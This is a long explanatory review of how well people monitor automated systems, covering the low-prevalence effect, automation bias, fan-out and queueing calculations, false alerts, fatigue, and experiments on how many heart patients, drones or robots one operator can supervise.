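People searching images also miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a fourfold rise, and notes that the same effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

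Other experiments have produced similar or higher miss rates. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer. Real targets are often much rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

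People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before they report a target, which also explains much of the decline in detection over a watch. They may also stop searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but there was no reliable change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets.

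This shift is partly sensible. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimises the total cost of a monitor's mistakes, where p is the share of cases that are errors:

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If a miss costs no more than a false alarm, and d′ is 2, the best criterion produces these results:

| Share of cases that are errors | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
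|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

When one case in a hundred is an error, a monitor who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would miss nine errors in ten. People usually shift their criterion less than this. Overall accuracy is also a poor way for an employer to judge monitors, because at one percent prevalence a monitor who never reports anything is right 99 percent of the time. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at that prevalence returns to 0 and the hit rate to 84 percent. To adopt that criterion, the monitor has to know how much worse a miss is and feel the difference.

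Feedback makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found a stricter criterion when participants were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because almost every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Many real monitors get no such feedback, so the experiments may overstate the shift for them. The average effect is also probably somewhat too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough usable data. But the effect grew as the gap in prevalence widened, and most experiments set prevalence at 2 to 5 percent. Few went below 1 percent, where much real monitoring takes place.

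A recent experiment casts doubt on whether the criterion is the main cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for 27 of them and in 50 percent for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the participants said whether they had been thinking about the search. They missed more targets and raised more false alarms when their minds had wandered, whereas a stricter criterion alone would have reduced the false alarms. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to most of their predictions of who would miss a target.

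I would not give up the criterion account on this evidence, and the researchers do not either.

The participants got no feedback, and the criterion shift is smallest without it. It is also odd that the low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering than the other group after displays with a target, but not clearly more after displays without one, since participants could not know beforehand which kind was coming. The criterion shift and mind wandering probably both contribute.

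In live monitoring, an error may pass while the person watching is still deciding, so ending a search too early may matter less than it does with a still image. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reaches that conclusion for searches of changing displays.

### Three displays of different quality

Most people who monitor automation watch several systems that are not equally reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people each watched three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time, respectively.

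The automation could miss something that was there or raise a false alarm about something that wasn't. Participants overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts the monitor to check. A company that judges its staff by how well they reject false alarms will therefore overestimate how well they catch misses. High workload made detection worse.

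Reliability itself made little difference to detection. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays, even though the worst one erred six times as often as the best. The researchers conclude that people by default form a single level of trust in the whole system. If so, people may monitor an unreliable machine too little when it is grouped with reliable ones.

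This result does not necessarily contradict the 1993 experiment, because the two studies compared different things. Parasuraman and colleagues found that it mattered whether reliability changed over time, while Foroughi and colleagues compared displays whose reliability was fixed at different levels. Each of their participants also had a poor display in view throughout, which may have kept them more alert to the good ones.

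None of the three displays was nearly as reliable as a mature industrial system. Much the same group later ran an experiment, reported in *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), in which 73 people watched three feeds for 40 minutes and the automation made only one miss and one false alarm. About a third of the participants caught the miss and about two-thirds caught the false alarm. Trust rose among those who did not notice the failures, which is consistent with learned carelessness.

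A more reliable machine can be the safer choice even if its monitor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine is right 95 percent of the time and its monitor catches 80 percent of its errors, one action in a hundred is an uncaught error. A machine that is right 99 percent of the time does no worse even if its monitor catches nothing. It is dangerous, though, to assume that the monitor will still catch 80 percent of the more reliable machine's errors, for instance to justify giving that machine more hazardous work.

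### Following the machine against the evidence

Complacency concerns how often a monitor checks, while automation bias concerns what the monitor believes when a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, conflicts with other available evidence. A complacent monitor never opens the second display, but a biased one may have it open and still believe the machine's output over what the display shows.

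Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots who received it shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Omissions are harder to classify, because a pilot who misses an unannounced fault may have taken the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong, or may not have looked at the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey's review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part.

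The distinction is still useful to someone investigating a missed error. If the logs show that the monitor never opened the relevant data, telling monitors to weigh the evidence more carefully will achieve little. If the monitor had the data open for a minute and approved the action anyway, more frequent checks won't help much. The review also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That may be too pessimistic, since Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer such errors when the experimenters held them accountable for accuracy.

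### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers often infer complacency from a missed error without working out how much checking the machine's error rate warranted. Someone watching several things should look less often at the one that seldom fails. Even a person who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so a miss alone does not prove complacency.

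The objection is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how far it reaches. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > k

where p is the chance that the machine has erred, h is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose that a machine errs once in a thousand actions, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and each check costs a dollar of the monitor's time. Checking every action pays only if an error costs more than $1,250. For a misfiled invoice that costs $50 to put right, each check saves four cents on average, so the monitor is right to skip most of them. For a drug dose where an error would cost $500,000, each check saves $400.

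The defence therefore works when checks take a lot of effort and errors do little harm. It also assumes that the monitor knows the error rate, but a monitor who has mostly stopped looking does not. A software update or a move to a new city can raise the error rate overnight, while the monitor goes on checking only as often as the old error rate warranted.

The person who saves the effort may also not be the person who bears the loss. In Tempe, the driver watched television and a pedestrian died. Withdrawing attention from one machine is justified only if that attention goes to something more valuable, and the driver had no other machine to watch.

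People's behaviour does not fit the rational account very well either. Participants in the three-display experiment did not look most at the display that was wrong 30 percent of the time, as they should have if they were allocating attention efficiently. They may not have had long enough to learn which display it was, but people who monitor systems at work often have the same difficulty.

Some checks are worth making even when the inequality implies they aren't, because they keep the estimate of p up to date. If a machine takes 10,000 actions a week, a monitor who checks a random one in fifty makes 200 checks. If the error rate then jumped from 0.1 to 3 percent, those checks would find about five errors on average in the first week, compared with usually none before.

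## Calculating the load that scale puts on one monitor

A manager can estimate how many machines one monitor could serve from how often a machine needs help and how long each intervention takes. The simplest estimate is nearly always too high because it leaves out the time machines spend waiting, the errors nobody reports and the false alarms that take up the monitor's time.

### Fan-out

The basic formula comes from *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003). When a person instructs a robot and then ignores it, the robot makes good progress until it meets an obstacle, finishes its task or strays off course. The time until its performance drops below an acceptable level is the neglect time, NT. The time the person then needs to get the robot going again is the interaction time, IT.

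Each robot therefore goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the person for IT of it. Its share of the person's attention is IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out, the number of robots that would use up all of that attention, is the inverse:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the person is helping, and NT / IT is the number of others that can run unattended in the meantime. A car with a human driver has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1.

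Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city pavements (this example and its figures are invented). Each robot needs one minute of help every 40 minutes. The neglect time is 39 minutes and the interaction time is 1 minute, so fan-out is 40. A monitor with 40 robots would have no free time and keep up only if each request arrived just as the previous one ended.

Both inputs depend on more than the robot. In Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004), groups of eight people raced to search mazes, with 18 simulated robots per person. The study measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. For robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, fan-out was 5.1 when obstacle density was 35 percent and 9.1 when it was 22 percent. At the higher density, a smaller screen that forced people to scroll reduced fan-out from 5.1 to 4.0. The number of robots one person can monitor in a quiet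 suburb may therefore be far too large for a city centre, even with the same robots and monitor.

Olsen and Wood also tried measuring neglect time in advance, by leaving a robot alone and timing how long it kept going. The results were consistently too high because people stepped in early, when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A manufacturer's figure for how long its machine can run unaided will probably overstate neglect time in the same way.

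Interaction time may also change with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to choose from. Understanding takes longer when the monitor has to switch between many different situations. Olsen and Goodrich suspect this switching limits fan-out more than anything else.

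In a later experiment, reported in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people use two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. Interaction time was slightly shorter with more robots, but people became worse at picking the robot that most needed them. Neglect time rose steeply, partly because people with only two robots kept interfering with them. The fan-out formula therefore gave a higher limit when its figures came from trials with more robots. A company that runs a pilot with two robots per monitor could calculate a quite different limit from one that uses eight.

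Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, partly because most studies mixed watching with intervening.

### Machines that wait

The fan-out formula assumes that the monitor starts on each problem the moment it arises. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, identify three kinds of delay. A vehicle waits during an interaction, while the operator works out what is wrong and what to do about it. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle. It also waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs anything. Interaction time already includes the delay during an interaction, so they add only the queue and the unnoticed problems, as a waiting time WT:

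fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each delivery robot waits an average of one minute before the monitor starts on it, fan-out drops from 40 to 20.5. If it waits three minutes, fan-out is below 11.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, nine of whom had some piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences, in two 30-minute sessions. One session had 7 events that required a change of plan and the other had 13. The average interaction took 82 seconds, and the average wait in the queue was 35 seconds. When a drone needed attention and the operator had not realised it, the average wait was 264 seconds.

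Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the operator was not busy with anything else, so the longest delays occurred while the operator was free to act. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. A manager who looks only at how busy operators are would miss most of the waiting time.

Including the waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four kinds of computer support the operators had. The drop was smallest for those with the most automation, where the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another kind of support warned of upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed attention.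 *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a companion paper by Cummings and Mitchell on the same simulation, describes the same fixation and reports that operators' strategies worked fairly well with every kind of support when workload was low.

Only three people used each kind of support, so the ranking of the four is unreliable. The gap between 35 and 264 seconds is easier to believe, at least when one person monitors four machines and queues are short. With 30 machines, the queue could well become the larger problem.

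The revised formula is also more a cautious bound than an accurate account of the monitor's time. It counts some time twice, because a robot waits in the queue while the monitor works on another robot, and the formula has already counted that work as the other robot's interaction time. This may be why Crandall and Cummings found that the formula's estimates were fairly steady whatever the number of robots in the trial, but lower than the four to six robots at which their participants did best.

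### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a monitor's time spent on active handling. In the simplest case it equals the span divided by the basic fan-out, so a monitor with 20 delivery robots has a utilisation of 50 percent. Cummings and Mitchell cite three publications, from 1978, 1983 and 2007, for the finding that performance deteriorates significantly when utilisation exceeds 70 percent. They did not test that limit themselves. The 1978 paper was about air traffic controllers and the 2007 one about supervising missiles, so 70 percent is only a reasonable first guess for other work.

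Their own results do agree with its general direction. Waits in the queue and waits caused by unnoticed problems were both significantly longer in the session with 13 changes of plan. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) review studies of one person controlling several vehicles and likewise conclude that capacity depends on the pace of operations as well as the computer support.

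Utilisation is a crude measure because it counts an hour of easy confirmations and an hour of hard diagnoses as the same load. It also omits the time a monitor spends watching for problems. Someone with a utilisation of 40 percent may be fully occupied if they spend the other 60 percent watching displays.

### The queue

Even when the monitor notices every request at once, waits grow much faster than the number of machines. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one server whose requests arrive at random and take a random time to handle:

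average wait = handling time × utilisation / (1 − utilisation)

The wait is the time before the monitor starts on the request. For the delivery robots, with an average handling time of one minute, the results are:

| Robots | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 4% |
| 28 | 70% | 2.3 minutes | 16% |
| 32 | 80% | 4 minutes | 29% |
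| 36 | 90% | 9 minutes | 55% |
| 40 | 100% | grows without limit | eventually all |

Going from 20 to 36 robots adds 80 percent to the work but multiplies the wait by nine. The wait grows faster than the work because random requests sometimes bunch together, and the monitor needs spare time to clear the backlog. A monitor at 50 percent utilisation has 30 seconds of every minute to catch up, while one at 90 percent has six.

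Whether a wait matters depends on how quickly the error does harm. A robot stuck at a kerb can usually wait five minutes. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that crews of the American Patriot missile system in the Iraq war had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire, and that Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. They attribute this to confusing displays, poor training and over-reliance on the computer, not to a queue, but a queue would make such a short deadline much harder to meet. If a monitor had 15 seconds to veto a delivery robot's move into traffic, 44 percent of the moves would begin before the monitor could look at them, even with 20 robots, a load that leaves the monitor idle half the time.

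One of the formula's assumptions is that handling times vary a great deal. The average wait would be half as long as the formula predicts if every request took exactly a minute, and longer than it predicts if most took seconds and a few took a quarter of an hour. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, interactions averaged 82 seconds with a standard deviation of 58 seconds, which would make the waits about a quarter shorter than predicted.

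The formula also assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue is. This is reasonable for a stream of documents waiting for approval, but a robot that has stopped for help usually can't send another request until somebody has dealt with the first. When I allow for this, the average wait with 36 robots is about 3 minutes instead of 9, and with 40 robots it settles at about 4.6 minutes. The queue is shorter because stuck robots send no new requests, but they also do no work, and each of the 40 robots is stuck for about an eighth of the time.

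The final assumptions are that the monitor has no other duties, takes requests in order and starts each one immediately. Ten minutes of paperwork per hour would leave only 50 minutes for robots, which raises the effective utilisation with 32 robots from 80 to 96 percent.

### Requests with a common cause

The most dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently. Suppose the mobile network fails and all 20 delivery robots stop at once. The monitor helps them one by one, taking a minute each, so the last robot waits 19 minutes and the average wait is nine and a half minutes, compared with one minute on an ordinary day. The company could not have predicted these delays from its records of average workload.

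Waymo faced this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote human agent for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and in some cases the slow responses added to the congestion.

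Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure". That description seems right, because the cars were behaving as their designers intended and the human staff could not keep up. A power cut is unusual for any one city, but a company that operates for years in several cities should expect one.

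Requests can also interfere with one another during such an event. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then have to free one car before helping the next, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system handles every car separately. Agents who take requests in the order they arrive may waste time on cars that are still blocked. Traffic that builds up behind the stopped cars may also create new situations that need an agent, making the queue longer.

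Software updates, mapping errors, snow and street festivals could all have similar effects. A fault in a model shared by hundreds of AI agents could too, since all of them might refer the same problem to their monitors in the same hour. A second monitor sharing the queue would shorten waits on ordinary days, but 100 simultaneous one-minute requests would still keep both monitors busy for 50 minutes.

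To plan for this, a manager needs to know not only the averages but also the largest number of machines that one cause could stop and how long each can safely stand still. If 20 robots can stop together and none may wait more than five minutes, one monitor cannot meet the requirement, however low the average utilisation, unless a single action can help several robots.

### Looking at many displays

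A machine enters the queue only when the monitor knows it is in trouble. If a machine makes an error without reporting it, the monitor has to be looking at the right display at the right time to notice.

The psychologist John Senders developed a theory of this load in the 1960s and studied people who watched several dials at once. He used a result from communications engineering that following a changing signal requires at least two samples for each cycle of its fastest component. A dial that can swing up and down once every ten seconds therefore needs a look every five seconds. If each look takes one second, the dial uses a fifth of the monitor's time, and five such dials use all of it. Senders' observers looked more often at the faster dials, roughly as the theory predicts, though they looked at the fastest less often than predicted and at the slowest more often.

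Suppose that a monitor divides looks equally among the displays, that each look takes two seconds, including the move to the next display, and that an error stays visible for 20 seconds (also invented figures). The monitor gets ten looks in that time. If the monitor checks eight displays in turn, at least one look is certain to fall on the error. With 40 displays, the chance is 25 percent. If the monitor looks at displays at random, the chance is about 74 percent with eight displays and 22 percent with 40.

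These figures are upper limits on the chance of noticing the error. Motivation and training can raise them only if they make the monitor's looks faster or better directed.

Giving every robot equal attention is often a poor policy, but the alternatives have drawbacks too. Olsen and Goodrich compare an operator who checks robots in turn to a security guard whose screen shows each camera for the same length of time, so that a fast intruder easily slips past. Letting the guard choose the camera should work better, but choosing takes effort, and more of it as the number of cameras grows. A computer could choose instead, for example by showing the camera with the most movement, but in a windstorm the guard would then see mostly waving trees. Similarly, a system that picks out robots making no progress might keep presenting one with a broken wheel that the operator would do better to abandon.

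Handling requests also leaves the monitor less time to look at the robots. Looking at each of 20 robots once takes 40 seconds, but a monitor at 50 percent utilisation has only half the time free, so a round takes about 80 seconds on average. With 36 robots, a round needs 72 seconds of looking, and at 90 percent utilisation the monitor has only six minutes free in each hour, so the round takes about 12 minutes. The monitor then looks at each robot a ninth as often, although the number of robots has less than doubled. An unreported error that lasts a minute or two will usually be over before the monitor sees it.

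### False alerts

Companies often add automatic alerts so that monitors don't have to watch every display. But when errors are rare, most alerts will be false even if the alert system is quite accurate.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 is an error, and that the alert system flags every error and 1 percent of correct actions. For every 10,000 actions, the monitor gets one true alert and about 100 false ones (1 percent of 9,999), so only about 1 percent of the alerts are real.

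The false alerts also determine how much one monitor can cover. At one minute per alert and 70 percent utilisation, a monitor can review 336 alerts in an eight-hour shift. These come from about 33,000 actions, of which only three or so are errors. If the company doubles its machines and their actions, the false alerts double too. Cutting the share of correct actions flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would increase coverage far more than hiring one more person, because the same monitor could then cover almost ten times as many actions.

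Designers can usually reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but the system then misses some real errors, and a monitor who relies on alerts will never see them. If the system flags 80 percent of errors and the monitor recognises 80 percent of those flagged, together they catch 64 percent of errors. The monitor's 80 percent is probably optimistic, because someone who finds one real error in 100 alerts is subject to the low-prevalence effect and also learns that alerts are usually wrong.

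### What fatigue does to the calculation

All of these figures assume that a monitor works as fast at the end of a shift as at the start. Fatigue can lengthen handling time, because a tired person takes longer to understand a situation and may have to read the same information twice. Suppose that it adds 10 percent, so that a one-minute request takes 66 seconds. The simple queue formula then gives:

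| Robots | Utilisation, rested | Average wait, rested | Utilisation, tired | Average wait, tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 minute | 55% | 1.3 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 4 minutes | 88% | 8.1 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 9 minutes | 99% | 109 minutes |

Hardly anyone would notice the slowdown with 20 robots, but with 32 the wait doubles. The figure of 109 minutes is theoretical, since the shift would end long before the queue settled at that average, but at this load the backlog would tend to build for the rest of the shift. The slowdown has more effect at higher loads because it uses up spare time, and a monitor near full utilisation has hardly any. The 10 percent is an assumption, and a manager should replace it with handling times recorded late in real shifts.

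Fatigue also makes the monitor check each display less often. With 32 robots, the slower handling cuts the monitor's free time from 20 to 12 percent, so a full round of the displays takes about 9 minutes instead of 5. The gaps between checks grow further if each check also takes longer or the monitor's mind wanders for part of the free time. Less frequent checks delay the discovery of problems, and this type of delay was the longest in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

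So a trial with fresh monitors can be misleading when the workload is close to the limit. A span of 36 might look tolerable in the first hour and fail in the sixth, even if the robots and the number of requests stay the same. Low utilisation therefore leaves a useful margin for fatigue, although too little activity brings the boredom and wandering attention that affect quiet watches.

### When load does not grow with numbers

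An operator's workload does not always grow in proportion to the number of machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for commanding groups of robots, built for an American military research programme. The operator chooses a tactic, and software breaks it down into movements for each vehicle. In a field experiment in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. If one command serves the whole group, giving it takes about the same effort for 20 vehicles as for 174.

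When robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. It can grow faster if the operator has to coordinate them personally. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two vehicles push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. Ten robots form 45 possible pairs and 20 form 190, so the work of keeping robots out of one another's way could roughly quadruple when their number doubles.

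A person who can give orders to 174 vehicles cannot necessarily catch errors in all of them. One command can send every vehicle to the same building, but noticing that one has gone to the wrong building still requires a look at that vehicle or an alert about it. Group control reduces the handling load and frees some time for looking, but the number of places where an error can occur stays the same.

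Group commands are most useful when many machines have the same problem. If hundreds of robotaxis request confirmation that a dark traffic light is a four-way stop, a supervisor could in principle answer once for all of them, but a wrong answer would also apply to all of them. The remote agent's mistake in Austin sent one car past a school bus. If the agent had given the same wrong instruction to the whole fleet, its cars could have kept passing stopped school buses until somebody noticed.

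## Checking the calculation against measured limits per operator

The formulas for span assume that monitors notice every request, take requests in order and work at a steady speed. Experiments that give people different numbers of patients, drones or screens test those assumptions, but their results seem hard to reconcile. In one study, five of six operators broke airspace rules when they had more than one drone. In another, six pilots seemed comfortable with an average of 76 drones. Much of the disagreement comes from what else the experimenters changed, or held constant, as they added machines.

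### One technician and up to 48 heart patients

Many hospitals attach sensors to patients at risk of dangerous heart rhythms and send the signals to a central station. A technician there watches many patients at once and phones the ward when something looks wrong. The number of patients per technician ranges from 16 to 72, according to the registry entry for Duke University's *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

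The best direct test of how much one operator can monitor is *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015). The experimenters assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients. The participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work. At some point a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. The experimenters timed how long each participant took to report it, with a goal of less than 20 seconds.

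Average response times rose significantly with the number of patients across the whole range, and participants also became worse at recognising less urgent events. Those with 48 patients missed the 20-second goal significantly more often than those with any smaller load, so late responses jumped somewhere between 40 and 48 patients.

Slides by Joines, King and Segall, which share the registry entry's title, list five average response times for technicians: 9.25, 9.9, 12.25, 11.25 and 13.7. The slides give no units or patient loads, but these are probably the trial's results in seconds, from the lightest load to the heaviest. If so, tripling the number of patients lengthened the average response by only about half. A technician who checked every patient in turn would have taken about three times as long to reach the right one at the heaviest load as at the lightest. Ventricular fibrillation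 looks so different from a normal rhythm that technicians probably notice it while looking elsewhere on the display, so the simple calculation for looking at many displays is too pessimistic here.

The slowest responses matter more than the average. The figure beside each average, presumably the standard deviation, is 1.8 for the first load, 3.7 for the fourth (40 patients) and 7 for the fifth (48 patients). If response times followed a bell curve, about 1 percent would exceed 20 seconds with 40 patients and 18 percent with 48, even though the average rises by only two and a half seconds. Eighteen percent of a group of eight or nine people is only one or two, which would hardly be a significant difference, so the real distribution probably had a longer tail than a bell curve. A hospital that tracked only average response times could easily miss such a change.

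AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, cites a study, apparently this one, as evidence that monitoring more than 40 patients significantly delays identifying serious arrhythmias. That is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the trial did not establish that 40 is safe. With eight or nine participants at each patient load and one cardiac arrest per participant, it could easily have missed a moderate rise in late responses at 40. It also provides no evidence about the technicians who watch 72.

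A quick technician may also have to wait for somebody on the ward to respond. For *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) staged simulated arrhythmias on two units in each of three hospitals. They timed the technicians in 62 simulations and the ward staff in 128. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier, and faster on units with the monitoring station on the same ward. Participants' experience made no difference.

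Responses were also faster when the technician called an intermediary, who then told the nurse, than when the technician called the nurse directly. This is presumably because a person at a desk can answer the phone sooner than a nurse who is with a patient. The units differed in many ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully isolate these factors. Still, if the figures on the slides are right, cutting a technician's load from 48 patients to 16 shortens the response by about four seconds on average, which is less than the delay from one unanswered call.

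### Four drones with four emergencies

Drone operators have a more active job than telemetry technicians, because when something goes wrong they have to steer the aircraft as well as report the problem. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, tested six operators of the ScanEagle, a small military reconnaissance drone, in a simulator at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Five of the six violated airspace when they managed more than one aircraft.

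The operators also let drones collide, left them in airspace they were not cleared to use, misdiagnosed some faults and failed to notice others. They reported difficulty handling two or more errors at once and avoiding tunnel vision during an emergency. Their pupils were larger when they had more than one aircraft, which suggests greater mental effort. McGuire and Monarrez conclude that ScanEagle operators are not yet ready to control several aircraft each.

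The scenarios were severe. In one, the operator checked and launched four drones in succession, and each developed an emergency at a different time. In another, all four had engine failures, so the operator had to decide which to recover first while keeping them apart. A third combined two engine failures with two uncontrolled climbs. Emergencies therefore increased with the number of drones and often overlapped.

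This makes the study a poor guide to routine operation. If each drone independently had an engine failure once in 1,000 flight hours (an invented figure), an operator flying four would see one failure every 250 hours and rarely two at once. But bad fuel, icing or a faulty software update could stop several engines together, and the study is a reasonable guide to that situation. An organisation planning to give each operator four drones would need either to rule out such common causes or to have more operators ready to take over.

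### One pilot with one, three or five aircraft

NASA separated several effects of span more carefully in an experiment with experienced drone pilots. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) and *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) both describe it. Each pilot flew three 40-minute simulations, one with a single aircraft, one with three and one with five. The aircraft were modelled on the large MQ-9 Reaper, and the order of the simulations varied between pilots.

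The pilots sent their aircraft to circle over assigned places for four or five minutes at a time. They also had to complete two urgent camera tasks, answer chat messages and avoid other traffic. Software warned them aloud when another aircraft was going to come too close, usually about 55 seconds ahead but sometimes only 25. They got no alert when an aircraft had finished circling, so they had to start an on-screen stopwatch for each aircraft and remember to check it.

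The results, averaged over pilots, were:

| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start avoiding traffic after an alert | 12.1 seconds | 15.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| Losses of safe separation caused by the pilot | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Time to answer a chat message | 44 seconds | 69 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Time spent circling beyond the assigned time | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 211 seconds |
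| Circling missions completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

When pilots went from one aircraft to five, they took about a quarter longer to respond to a spoken alert, and finished aircraft spent 13 times as long circling. This agrees with Cummings and Mitchell's finding that drones waited much longer for an operator who did not know they needed attention than for one who was merely busy. The results also suggest that pilots under pressure protect the task they consider most important and delay the others. A supervisor could therefore use delays in minor tasks as a sign that the span is too large, well before a near miss.

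The simple queue calculation was fairly accurate when two drones needed help at once. The pilot could display the traffic around only one drone at a time. If the displayed drone and another both had conflicts, the pilot usually dealt with the displayed one first. The other then waited about 30 seconds for a response, compared with about 15 when it had the only conflict. The extra wait is roughly the time it took to handle the first conflict. If each further conflict added another 15 seconds, the pilot would reach the fourth after about 60 seconds, too late for an alert that gives 55 seconds' notice.

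The separation results look reassuring. They show that pilots could handle the same number of alerts while looking after more aircraft, and Rorie and colleagues describe the alert system as surprisingly adaptive to the control of several aircraft. Every 40-minute simulation contained six traffic conflicts, whether the pilot had one aircraft or five, so the average per aircraft fell from six to 1.2. In a real airspace, five aircraft would probably meet more conflicts than one, and the experiment did not test how pilots perform when alerts increase along with the number of aircraft.

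Losses of separation were also too rare to compare. Each column of the table covers about 90 conflicts. Even if pilots with one aircraft lost separation at the same underlying rate as pilots with five, they would have about a one in seven chance of no losses in 90 conflicts.

Sixteen pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one from the results for being extremely slow and losing separation unusually often. That is defensible for describing a typical pilot, but a span set for a whole workforce has to allow for slower people, and one pilot in 16 is not especially rare. Pilots' ratings of their own workload more than doubled between one aircraft and five. One pilot called five "definitely the workload max" and recommended two-hour duty cycles because the work was exhausting. The trials lasted only 40 minutes, so they don't show how pilots would have fared in a second or third hour.

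### Seventy-six delivery drones

The strongest claim that the number of drones per operator does not matter comes from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024). Oregon State University researchers worked with Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, to test six of its pilots on simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth.

Each of the six pilots completed two one-hour trials. In the first, three pilots had an average of about 27 drones in the air from 10 launch sites, and the other three had about 31 from 24 sites. In the second, all six had an average of about 76 drones from 24 sites. In every trial, one crewed aircraft entered the area, two more entered later, and towards the end the weather became too bad to fly.

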